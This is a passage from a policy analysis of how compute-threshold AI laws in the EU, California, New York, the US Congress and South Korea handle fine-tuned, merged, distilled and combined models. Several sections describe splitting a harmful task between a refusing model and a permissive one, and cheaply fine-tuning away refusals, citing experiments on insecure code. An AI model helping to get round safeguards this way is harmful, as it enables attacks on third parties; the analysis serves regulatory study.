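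A better reply is that the most dangerous combinations may still contain a frontier model that would exceed the threshold by itself. The task-splitting experiments partly support this, because the weak models often needed a much stronger one. The threshold should also cover more of the strong component models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26.

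But the strong part doesn't have to be the largest model available, since Claude 3 Haiku helped Llama 2 70B almost as much as Opus did. Regulators may also raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP for the EU because they think 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Ten models of 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, all above the current threshold, would fall below the new one. Even when the strong model is above the threshold, the resulting assessment is of that model and may not include a system someone later builds with it.

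Adding up the compute of all the parts would catch more systems, but most of them would be harmless. Any product that calls a 10^26 model, such as a note-taking app, would have a total of at least 10^26. A home assistant with four small models for speech, translation, images and text would cross the 10^25 threshold if each model had taken 3 × 10^24 to train.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that covering too many systems does little harm if the only duty is to register, since that just adds some paperwork. This is persuasive for a few hundred models from large companies, but less so for every app that uses one, because the few registrations that mattered would be hard to find among the rest. Many app builders also couldn't fill in the form because they don't know how much compute went into another company's model. An agent that chooses among models while it runs may not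 even have a fixed list of models whose compute could be added up.

Counting inference raises a similar problem. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into its equivalent in training compute and add it to the model's total. Ord objects that current thresholds try to separate dangerous models from safe ones, whereas a threshold that counts inference would depend on how each person uses a model. As a possible compromise, he suggests covering models above 10^26 FLOP, and also those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if they were trained to benefit from heavy inference. He concedes that this would be more complex and leave fewer clear lines.

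All of these corrections lose some of the simplicity that made training compute an attractive measure. A developer can estimate training compute as 6 × N × D before training begins, but can't know how many calls a user will make years later or which other models that user will connect.

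## How do compute-threshold laws treat fine-tuned, merged and distilled models?

Training compute can be ambiguous even for a single set of weights. Developers often build a new model from an old one, so a law has to settle whether the old model's compute counts towards the new model's total, and which company is responsible for the new model. The EU has detailed guidance on both points. The American laws cover counting in a single sentence, which works well when one company does all the training but poorly when several share it.

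### Which laws use a compute threshold?

| Law | Status | Threshold | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model rules apply since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of models on the EU market, wherever they are based |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Developers of models above the threshold, with more duties if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
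| New York's RAISE Act | Amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | As in California |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill from July 2026 | 10^26 | Developers of models above the threshold, with more duties for larger companies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Businesses whose AI systems reach the threshold and meet further conditions |

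The EU has two thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's provider must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

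To avoid the stricter duties, a provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But the Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests, make a capable model harmless.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

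New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced most of it with text close to California's law. The replacement, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), requires every developer of a model above the threshold to publish a short report when releasing it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

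The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set a similar rule nationwide. A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to undergo assessments by licensed independent organisations. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the congressional term ends in early January 2027.

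The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This fits the expectation that ordinary models will use ever more compute. But developers also get more capability from the same amount of compute each year, and the department could not respond by covering models trained with less.

South Korea applies its threshold to AI systems rather than models. A system is covered only if it reaches 10^26 FLOP, uses the most advanced technology, and can cause serious, widespread harm.

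### When does a fine-tuner become a provider in the EU?

The AI Act does not settle who is responsible when one company modifies another's model, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream developer becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

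Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a third of the compute means about a third of the training data. A developer that fine-tunes a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could add almost 5 trillion more without becoming a provider. The same extra data takes more compute in a larger model, so the Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now.

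A fine-tuner that becomes a provider usually has to document only what it changed and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the fine-tuner takes on the stricter duties, including notifying the Commission within two weeks.

Some fine-tuners can't find out how much compute the original took. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines give them fixed figures:

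- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original model poses systemic risk
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it does not

These fallback figures can be far lower than a third of the model's actual training compute. For a systemic-risk model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 3 × 10^25, nine times the fallback. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, a third is 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the fallback. Two companies could therefore fine-tune the same model in the same way, and only the one that didn't know the model's training compute would become a provider.

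That should be uncommon with open models, because their developers often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, and the guidelines accept estimates within 30%. With a closed model, the customer usually fine-tunes through the developer's service and never holds the weights. The guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so the original developer may remain responsible.

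The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is over the threshold. But the second company added only 22%, so it does not become a provider, and the first company's model is still at 9 × 10^24. Neither seems to have systemic-risk duties for the finished model unless the Commission designates it as a systemic risk, which it can do for a model of any size. The gap exists for any base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since adding a third to a smaller one can't reach 10^25.

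The guidelines also do not explain how to treat a chain of modifications. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original model's training compute, each could argue that its own work is below a third, although together they have nearly doubled the compute.

A more serious problem for safety is that compute is a poor measure of what fine-tuning changes. A developer can remove a model's refusals with very little compute, then use that model alongside a stronger one that refuses. In principle, the Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only an indication. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm site Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as calling for a case-by-case assessment. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more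 rigidly, saying that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider remains responsible for small modifications, because it should foresee their effects. The Commission treats those who make large modifications as providers partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the risk. A company that releases the weights of a systemic-risk model would then have to allow for people removing its refusals, which is a good reason to test the model without them.

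### What if the original developer keeps training?

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later changes that the provider makes, or pays someone else to make, are part of the same model. A company that fine-tunes its own model with half as much compute as it used to train the original still has one model and one continuing set of duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses the same contrast between original and downstream developers.

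When a company fine-tunes its own model, the added compute counts toward the threshold. If the company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25 and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. For this reason, the Commission's guidelines tell providers to keep track of their compute even after release.

This approach stops developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting a long training run into smaller ones. It also affects deadlines, because the extra time for models released before August 2025 covers their whole lifecycle. A developer that heavily retrains an old model can apparently keep the 2027 deadline, while a competitor with an equally capable new model has to comply now.

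### Did the EU revise its rules in 2026?

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that the Commission was preparing an update and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change by April 2026, and that tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold within months.

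The one-third rule also seems to be unchanged, since the Commission's page for *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presented the original guidelines in August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has since added answers to common questions. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, responsibility for a modified model may depend on how extensive the modification is and who controls the resulting system. Control may therefore matter more in practice than a pure compute test suggests.

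Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would make some fine-tuners count as providers at a lower level of compute, though with lighter duties. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. A fine-tuner that didn't know the model's compute would then have to use the fallback for ordinary models, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP it would otherwise use.

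### How do the American laws add up compute?

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." to an earlier foundation model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs.) New York's replacement text uses the same words, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same ones.

SB 53 settles whether fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold, which earlier American rules had left open. Pistillo and Villalobos found nothing about fine-tuning in the 2023 executive order. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26 FLOP. A developer could have avoided the threshold by training a model to just below it and then fine-tuning the model at length. Under SB 53, a single developer can no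 longer avoid the threshold this way.

But the clause is unclear when one company trains the model and another fine-tunes it. "The developer" could mean whoever made the latest modification, in which case the total includes every company's compute. Or the total could include only a single company's compute. The words "the original training run" favour the first reading, since they don't specify who carried it out.

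Even on that reading, the second company may have no duties, because the laws define developers separately from models. The New York text defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the technical specifications. This most naturally means that the company itself must have used more than 10^26 operations. The fine-tuned model could then be a frontier model without a frontier developer. California's definition has the same structure.

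A regulator could reply that the technical specifications include the cumulative clause, so the compute from the original training run counts toward the fine-tuner's total. That reading is possible, but it makes the words about how much compute the person has used almost pointless. It would also be harsh on a small company, which could become a frontier developer by briefly fine-tuning a large open model.

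The more natural reading also has a drawback, because a company could take an open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, remove its safeguards and release the result without having duties under either law, unless its own training run was also enormous. The original developer would have to report on the model it released, but not on the altered version.

The FRONTIER Act defines a developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model with enough compute. It does not explicitly require the entity itself to have used that much compute, so a fine-tuner seems somewhat more likely to qualify.

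The bill uses the term "substantial modification" in its clause on adding up compute, but defines it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights uses no training compute, and the definition covers only frontier models, so it does little to help decide whether a model is one. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria.

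### What happens when developers merge models?

Merging takes hardly any compute, so a law that counted only the merge would never cover the result. The EU guidelines avoid this by including the compute used to produce the weights being merged. The same rule applies when a developer starts a new model from existing weights, as in model expansion.

The guidelines don't state whether to count a shared base model's compute once or several times. Suppose a developer makes two versions of a base trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, using another 1.5 × 10^24 for each, and merges them. The total is 9 × 10^24 if the base counts once and 1.5 × 10^25 if it counts twice, and only the second total is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues' proposal to count the base once is the sensible choice, because the developer trained it only once.

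It is also unsettled how the one-third rule applies to merging. A company that merges another developer's model into its own copy of a base model uses almost no compute to do so. But if the compute used to train the other model counts as "used for the modification", the company may have become a provider.

The New York text, SB 53 and the definitions in the FRONTIER Act have no rule on merging. A merge might count as a "material modification", but that adds only the compute used for the merge unless the law also counts the compute used to train the other model. The phrase "the original training run" implies that a model has a single line of descent.

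Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tunes two versions of it with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP each, and merges them. Each version totals 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold, but the merged model reaches 1.1 × 10^26 if both sets of fine-tuning count. Counting both is probably the better reading, because the same developer applied both to the same base model. The company could still argue that the merged model descends from one version and that the other was a separate product.

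### What happened to New York's distillation clause?

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, with no minimum amount of training compute. At the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the ordinary threshold.

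S8828 repealed this definition and replaced it with one that has no distillation clause. A frontier model is now a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later modifications. A student model trained on a frontier model's answers has its own weights and training run, so its compute total starts from zero.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's definitions have no distillation clause either. This omission is significant because Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards that came with them. Still, the old clause would have covered only expensive student models and missed most of the cheap ones that outsiders make by fine-tuning an open model on a few thousand answers.

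The EU expressly excludes the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. But a developer that trains a model on synthetic data (data that another model generated) must count the compute used to generate that data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes the compute used for outputs the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

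Generating a student's training data can add more to its compute total than training it does. Suppose a teacher uses 10^12 FLOP per token, and training the student takes 10^24 FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens adds another 10^24, for a total of 2 × 10^24, well below the threshold of 10^25. But if the developer generates ten trillion tokens and keeps a tenth of them, generation takes 10^25 FLOP. The total is then 1.1 × 10^25, and the student is presumed to pose systemic risk.

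The rule does not apply to synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. In the example, the student's total would apparently fall back to 10^24 FLOP if it were trained on a public dataset containing the same trillion tokens. The rule is also hard to apply when a developer buys another company's outputs, since it may not know how large the teacher is or how much compute each answer took.

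A student model may also have the same legal status as its teacher if the same company makes both. The guidelines cite distillation and merging as reasons it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so they treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. A company might therefore have the same duties for a small model that it distils from its own systemic-risk model. But if the student had its own large pre-training run, it could equally count as a new model.

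The American texts contain no rule on synthetic data. They count compute used for training runs and modifications, so compute used to generate data does not count unless a regulator treats it as part of the training run that uses the data.

### One family of models under five laws

An example shows the differences. Company A trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Either A or another company, B, then fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. B merges its version with one from company C, which fine-tuned the same base model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Company D then trains a new model on the merged model's outputs with 10^24 FLOP. The table assumes that all four companies operate in every jurisdiction, are large enough for the laws to apply and make general-purpose language models.

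| Step | EU | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, if passed | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trains the base | Systemic-risk duties for A | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A fine-tunes it | Same model, same duties | Covered, at 1.1 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered if it meets the other conditions |
| B fine-tunes it instead | No provider duties for B if it can estimate A's compute, systemic-risk duties if it can't | **Uncertain:** the model may be covered, but B probably isn't | **Uncertain:** B is more likely to be covered | **Uncertain** |
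| B merges its version with C's | **Uncertain:** depends on whether C's compute counts | **Uncertain:** B probably isn't covered | **Uncertain** | **Uncertain** |
| D distils the result | General-purpose duties, but no systemic-risk duties unless private synthetic data takes the total above 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

In the third row, B's fine-tuning uses 22% of the base model's compute, below the EU's one-third threshold. If B can't estimate the base model's compute, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies, and B has used six times that. In the fourth row, B's and C's fine-tuning together use 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 39% of the base model's compute, so B would become a provider if C's work counts as part of B's modification.

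The EU covers more of the steps mainly because its threshold is ten times lower. If A's base model had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP and B had added 2 × 10^24, the EU would have much the same difficulty as the American states with work divided between developers.

### Could different counting rules close the gaps?

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting compute totals so that models with similar capabilities fall under the same rules, regardless of how developers built them. They would add fine-tuning compute to a model's total only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one step or several combined.

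They get this figure from a scaling law for language models. They estimate that test loss varies by about 1% from chance alone, so it must fall by about 2% for them to be confident that a model has really got better. Under the scaling law, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the compute. They round this 14.4% increase up.

The rule is meant to separate disguised retraining from ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. When they wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, too many for a regulator to follow. They estimated that 15% of a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $15 million, so the rule would affect only large organisations.

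They preferred this to counting all fine-tuning, partly because a fully cumulative rule also counts training that makes a model safer. California and New York chose the cumulative rule anyway. A model trained with 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP would cross their threshold if its developer used 1% more compute to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The incentive to skip that training is probably weak, since few models will be that close to the threshold, and a developer can plan for the extra compute.

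The 15% figure has better empirical support than the EU's one-third, which the Commission bases on an expectation rather than an experiment. But the figures have different purposes, since Pistillo and Villalobos look for the smallest detectable improvement in general ability, while the Commission looks for a change large enough to make someone else responsible. Neither figure captures narrow but dangerous changes. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

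In the example, B's 22% would count, which brings the fine-tuned model to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That alone would not make B responsible under the American definitions. Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest a duty to report fine-tuning once it passes 15%, modelled on the EU's two-week notice. This duty could apply to B directly if lawmakers imposed it on whoever does the fine-tuning.

For distilled models, they recommend allowing for up to about a tenfold saving in compute. The full allowance would treat D's model as if it had taken 10^25 FLOP, which is at the EU threshold but not above it, and a tenth of the American threshold. The factor is also hard to justify as a general rule. It comes partly from examples of student models that are much smaller than their teachers but don't necessarily match their performance. In one controlled comparison they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary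 ones with 60% less compute, a saving of only two and a half times.

Model expansion raises a similar difficulty. If the regulator assumed that expansion saved 20% of the training compute, a model would exceed the EU threshold once its developer used more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the regulator assumed 76%, that figure would fall to 2.4 × 10^24. The result for any model in between would depend on the regulator's estimate. The Commission's later guidelines use a simpler rule, which counts the compute used to produce the reused weights without adjusting for savings.

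Regulators can also adjust for distillation only if they know it happened. A developer that trains on its own model's outputs can easily report this. The companies that Anthropic accuses of secretly collecting Claude's answers have a strong incentive to hide it, and the amount of compute they used would not reveal it.

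## How do these laws treat systems assembled from models?

Connecting models to one another or to tools uses no training compute, so the rules for fine-tuned, merged and distilled models don't cover it. A law can still reach an assembled system by regulating AI systems directly, as the EU does, or by making a model's developer consider what others will build with it. Three cases show how far each approach goes:

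- A start-up downloads three open models, each trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and chains them into an agent that breaks into computer networks. It sells the agent to companies that want to test their own defences.
- A firm rents a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, builds a scaffold around it and sells the result as a programming agent.
- A person privately combines a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a permissive model from another company, and uses the pair to attack computers.

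| Law | Start-up | Firm that rents a frontier model | Private person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Few duties, because hacking tools are not on the high-risk list | Few duties unless the agent has a high-risk purpose. The model's developer has systemic-risk duties | Probably none. Each developer has duties for its own model |
| California, New York and the FRONTIER Act (if passed) | None for anyone | None for the firm. The developer must report on the model | None. A developer must report on its own model if it is above the threshold |
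| South Korea | Probably none | Possibly some for the firm | Probably none |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | None for anyone | None for the firm. The developer would have had to consider scaffolds | None. The developer of a covered model would have had to consider combinations |

The private person still commits a crime by breaking into a computer, but none of these laws clearly requires anyone to assess what the start-up's three models can do together. South Korea's law comes closest to covering the firm with the scaffold, because its compute threshold applies to systems. That threshold would still not cover the start-up, whose models total only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

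### When does the EU regulate the whole system?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains how the AI Act divides responsibility for an agent. The company that trained the model has the duties for general-purpose models, and the company that built the agent has the duties for AI systems. A company that did both has both sets of duties. An agent builder that uses someone else's model has to obtain the model's technical documentation and allow for its known limitations when managing risk.

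Most duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent is not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, ensure human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

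The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would explicitly treat several AI systems as one if they form a larger system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. For example, a recruitment product might have one module that extracts work histories from applications, another that ranks the applicants and a third that drafts rejections. The first module might be exempt by itself because it performs a narrow procedural task, but it would lose the exemption as part of the product. The rule also covers agents that work together through linked actions.

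Parts can be harmless separately and risky together, as Spera's proof shows, and this rule allows for that. But the rule applies only if the combination has a listed purpose, whatever else it can do. The start-up's agent has three linked parts and no listed purpose, so the rule doesn't cover it. The Commission can add uses to the list, subject to conditions, and must review the list every year. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding.

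A provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents determine a system's intended purpose. Misuse falls outside that purpose, so the programming agent does not become a high-risk system when a customer uses it to attack a hospital. According to the European Commission, however, a general-purpose system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses.

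An office assistant that could rank job applicants may therefore be high-risk under the Act while an agent sold for breaking into networks is not. The Act is modelled on product safety law, where the main consideration is what a product is for. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it. But the Code's commitments are for companies that provide models, so they don't apply to a start-up that only connects them.

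Some of the AI Act's rules apply to systems that are not high-risk. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or other interactive AI system, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The Act also bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation. Its duties for people who use AI systems don't cover purely personal, non-professional use, so a private person who combines models will usually have none of these duties.

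A newer ban shows that the EU can regulate a system by what it foreseeably does. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from selling systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any system for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for hacking agents, but it would be harder to apply to combinations of models. The ban covers unintended results only if they require no significant technical modification, and a provider could argue that connecting its system to another company's model is such a modification.

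### Who has to share information along the supply chain?

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider's duties pass to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a customer that adapted the programming agent to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system.

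Under the 2026 regulation, the original provider must then give the new one adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models, tools and other components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

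These provisions would help the builder of a composite recruitment system learn about its parts. They don't help with the hacking agent, because they apply only to high-risk systems. A separate rule requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to anyone who builds a system with their models, whatever the system's purpose. But the European Commission notes that developers of open models can be exempt if the model poses no systemic risk, so the start-up may receive no documentation for any of its three models.

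Most of the required information also goes from the model's developer to the system's builder. If the firm with the programming agent discovers that its scaffold makes the rented model much better at hacking, Article 25 does not require it to tell the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen existing information gaps among model providers, system providers and the businesses that use the systems. They call this a "many hands" problem because each company is responsible for only part of the result.

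Supervision can also be split between authorities. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office supervises both the model and the system if companies in the same group made them, with exceptions for some sectors. If a separate firm builds the scaffold, a national authority generally supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the model. Neither body is clearly responsible for finding out how much the scaffold adds to the model's abilities.

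The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that could settle some of these questions. A more basic problem, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, is that the current definitions leave it unclear where a system with several components ends. The start-up's agent is clearly one system because one company sells it, but the boundary is less obvious when agents from different companies hire one another for a single job.

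### Can the Commission consider a model's tools?

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the European Commission should consider when it designates a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly small model that becomes very capable when it can search the web and run code.

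This is the Act's most direct way to account for scaffolds when regulating a model, but it has two limits. The Commission would designate a single model, which would need capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The start-up's three models might not meet that standard individually, even if their combination did. Designation would also place the new duties on the model's developer, who may never have heard of the start-up.

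The Commission describes its thinking on AI agents as preliminary. It has sought outside technical help evaluating agents' safety and security, which could give it better evidence for a designation.

### What do the American laws say about combined software?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on companies that train frontier models and have no separate rules for AI systems. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, explains that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds on other companies' models. The start-up and the firm with the programming agent therefore have no duties under either law, however capable their products are.

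The laws still account for customers combining models with other things. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to others for "combination with other software". A developer that rents its model to the firm is therefore deploying it and must publish a report on the model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

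SB 53 does not specify which combinations a developer should test. It requires developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could apparently comply by describing a method that tests only its own model.

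The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition of "deploy" but goes slightly further on tools. A developer that adds a feature to its model would have to publish a new disclosure if the change requires a new risk assessment. This could cover a developer that gives its own model access to a code runner. It would not clearly cover a customer who does the same, because the Act places the duties on the developer.

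California's legislature acknowledged in its law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation. An earlier version of the bill covered some models below the compute threshold, but lawmakers removed them to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers.

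California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both aims are sensible, but they favour measures such as training compute over the abilities of a system that someone may assemble years later.

The gap also limits what the state learns after an accident. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" in terms of frontier models, so a disaster caused by the start-up's agent would not count, even if it killed hundreds of people. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. New York's regulator has broader rulemaking power than California's, but would presumably have to keep to the definitions in New York's law.

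### What would SB 1047 have changed?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, treated scaffolds as part of the developer's responsibility. Its final text defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, explicitly including giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. A copy of a covered model combined with other software was a "covered model derivative", and the bill's safety rules applied to derivatives as well as to the original.

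Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a plan for testing whether the model's derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including how the tests would account for later modifications. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model. In the second case, the developer would have had to consider scaffolds like the firm's before renting out its model. The firm would have had no such duty, because the bill defined a developer as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one with a large amount of compute.

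Earlier drafts of the bill treated combinations differently. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a version that exempted derivatives from most requirements, even derivatives made by the original developer. A developer could have escaped those requirements just by copying its model to other hardware. The committee fixed this in June 2024 by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

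The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers might be liable for uses they could not control, and argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. This objection is partly valid for combinations, because a developer can't test its model with other models that don't exist yet. The bill partly addressed it by requiring developers to take reasonable care rather than guarantee safety. But despite its breadth, the bill would not have covered the start-up, because all three of its models were far below the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs.

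### Can harmless outputs "materially contribute" to harm?

SB 53, New York's law and the FRONTIER Act all exclude harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. None of the definitions explains the phrase. The phrase would be hard to apply to the third case, where the capable model might write only ordinary programs while the permissive one turns them into an attack.

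In California, the developer may not need this exclusion. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A model that writes ordinary code for another model has arguably done none of these things, because the other model carries out the attack.

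The FRONTIER Act is broader in this respect because it also covers help with a cyber weapon if that help is not publicly available. SB 1047 would have been broader still. It covered sufficiently destructive attacks on critical infrastructure by "a model" if the covered model had materially enabled the harm, so a different model could have carried out the attack.

If the definition is met and the question is whether the capable model materially contributed to harm, the text gives little support for excluding harmless outputs. It refers to the model's contribution, not to whether its output was harmful. A developer might argue for that exclusion, and it would be easy to apply, but it would also excuse the developer whenever an attacker split a task so that the model's output was harmless.

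A better test is how much the model's help increased the chance of harm. If a weak model succeeds at a rate of w alone and p with help, and the help never turns a success into a failure, the share of the pair's successes that depended on the help is (p − w)/p. In Jones and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, the share that depended on Claude 3 Opus's help was 92% with Llama 2 70B (where the success rate rose from 3.3% to 42.7%), 51% with Mistral 7B and 19% with Mixtral 8x7B.

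If "material" meant that the harm would probably not have happened without the model, Opus's contribution would be material with Llama, borderline with Mistral and not material with Mixtral, even though Opus did the same kind of work each time. A lower standard, such as anything more than a trivial contribution, would cover all three pairs and probably much ordinary assistance too.

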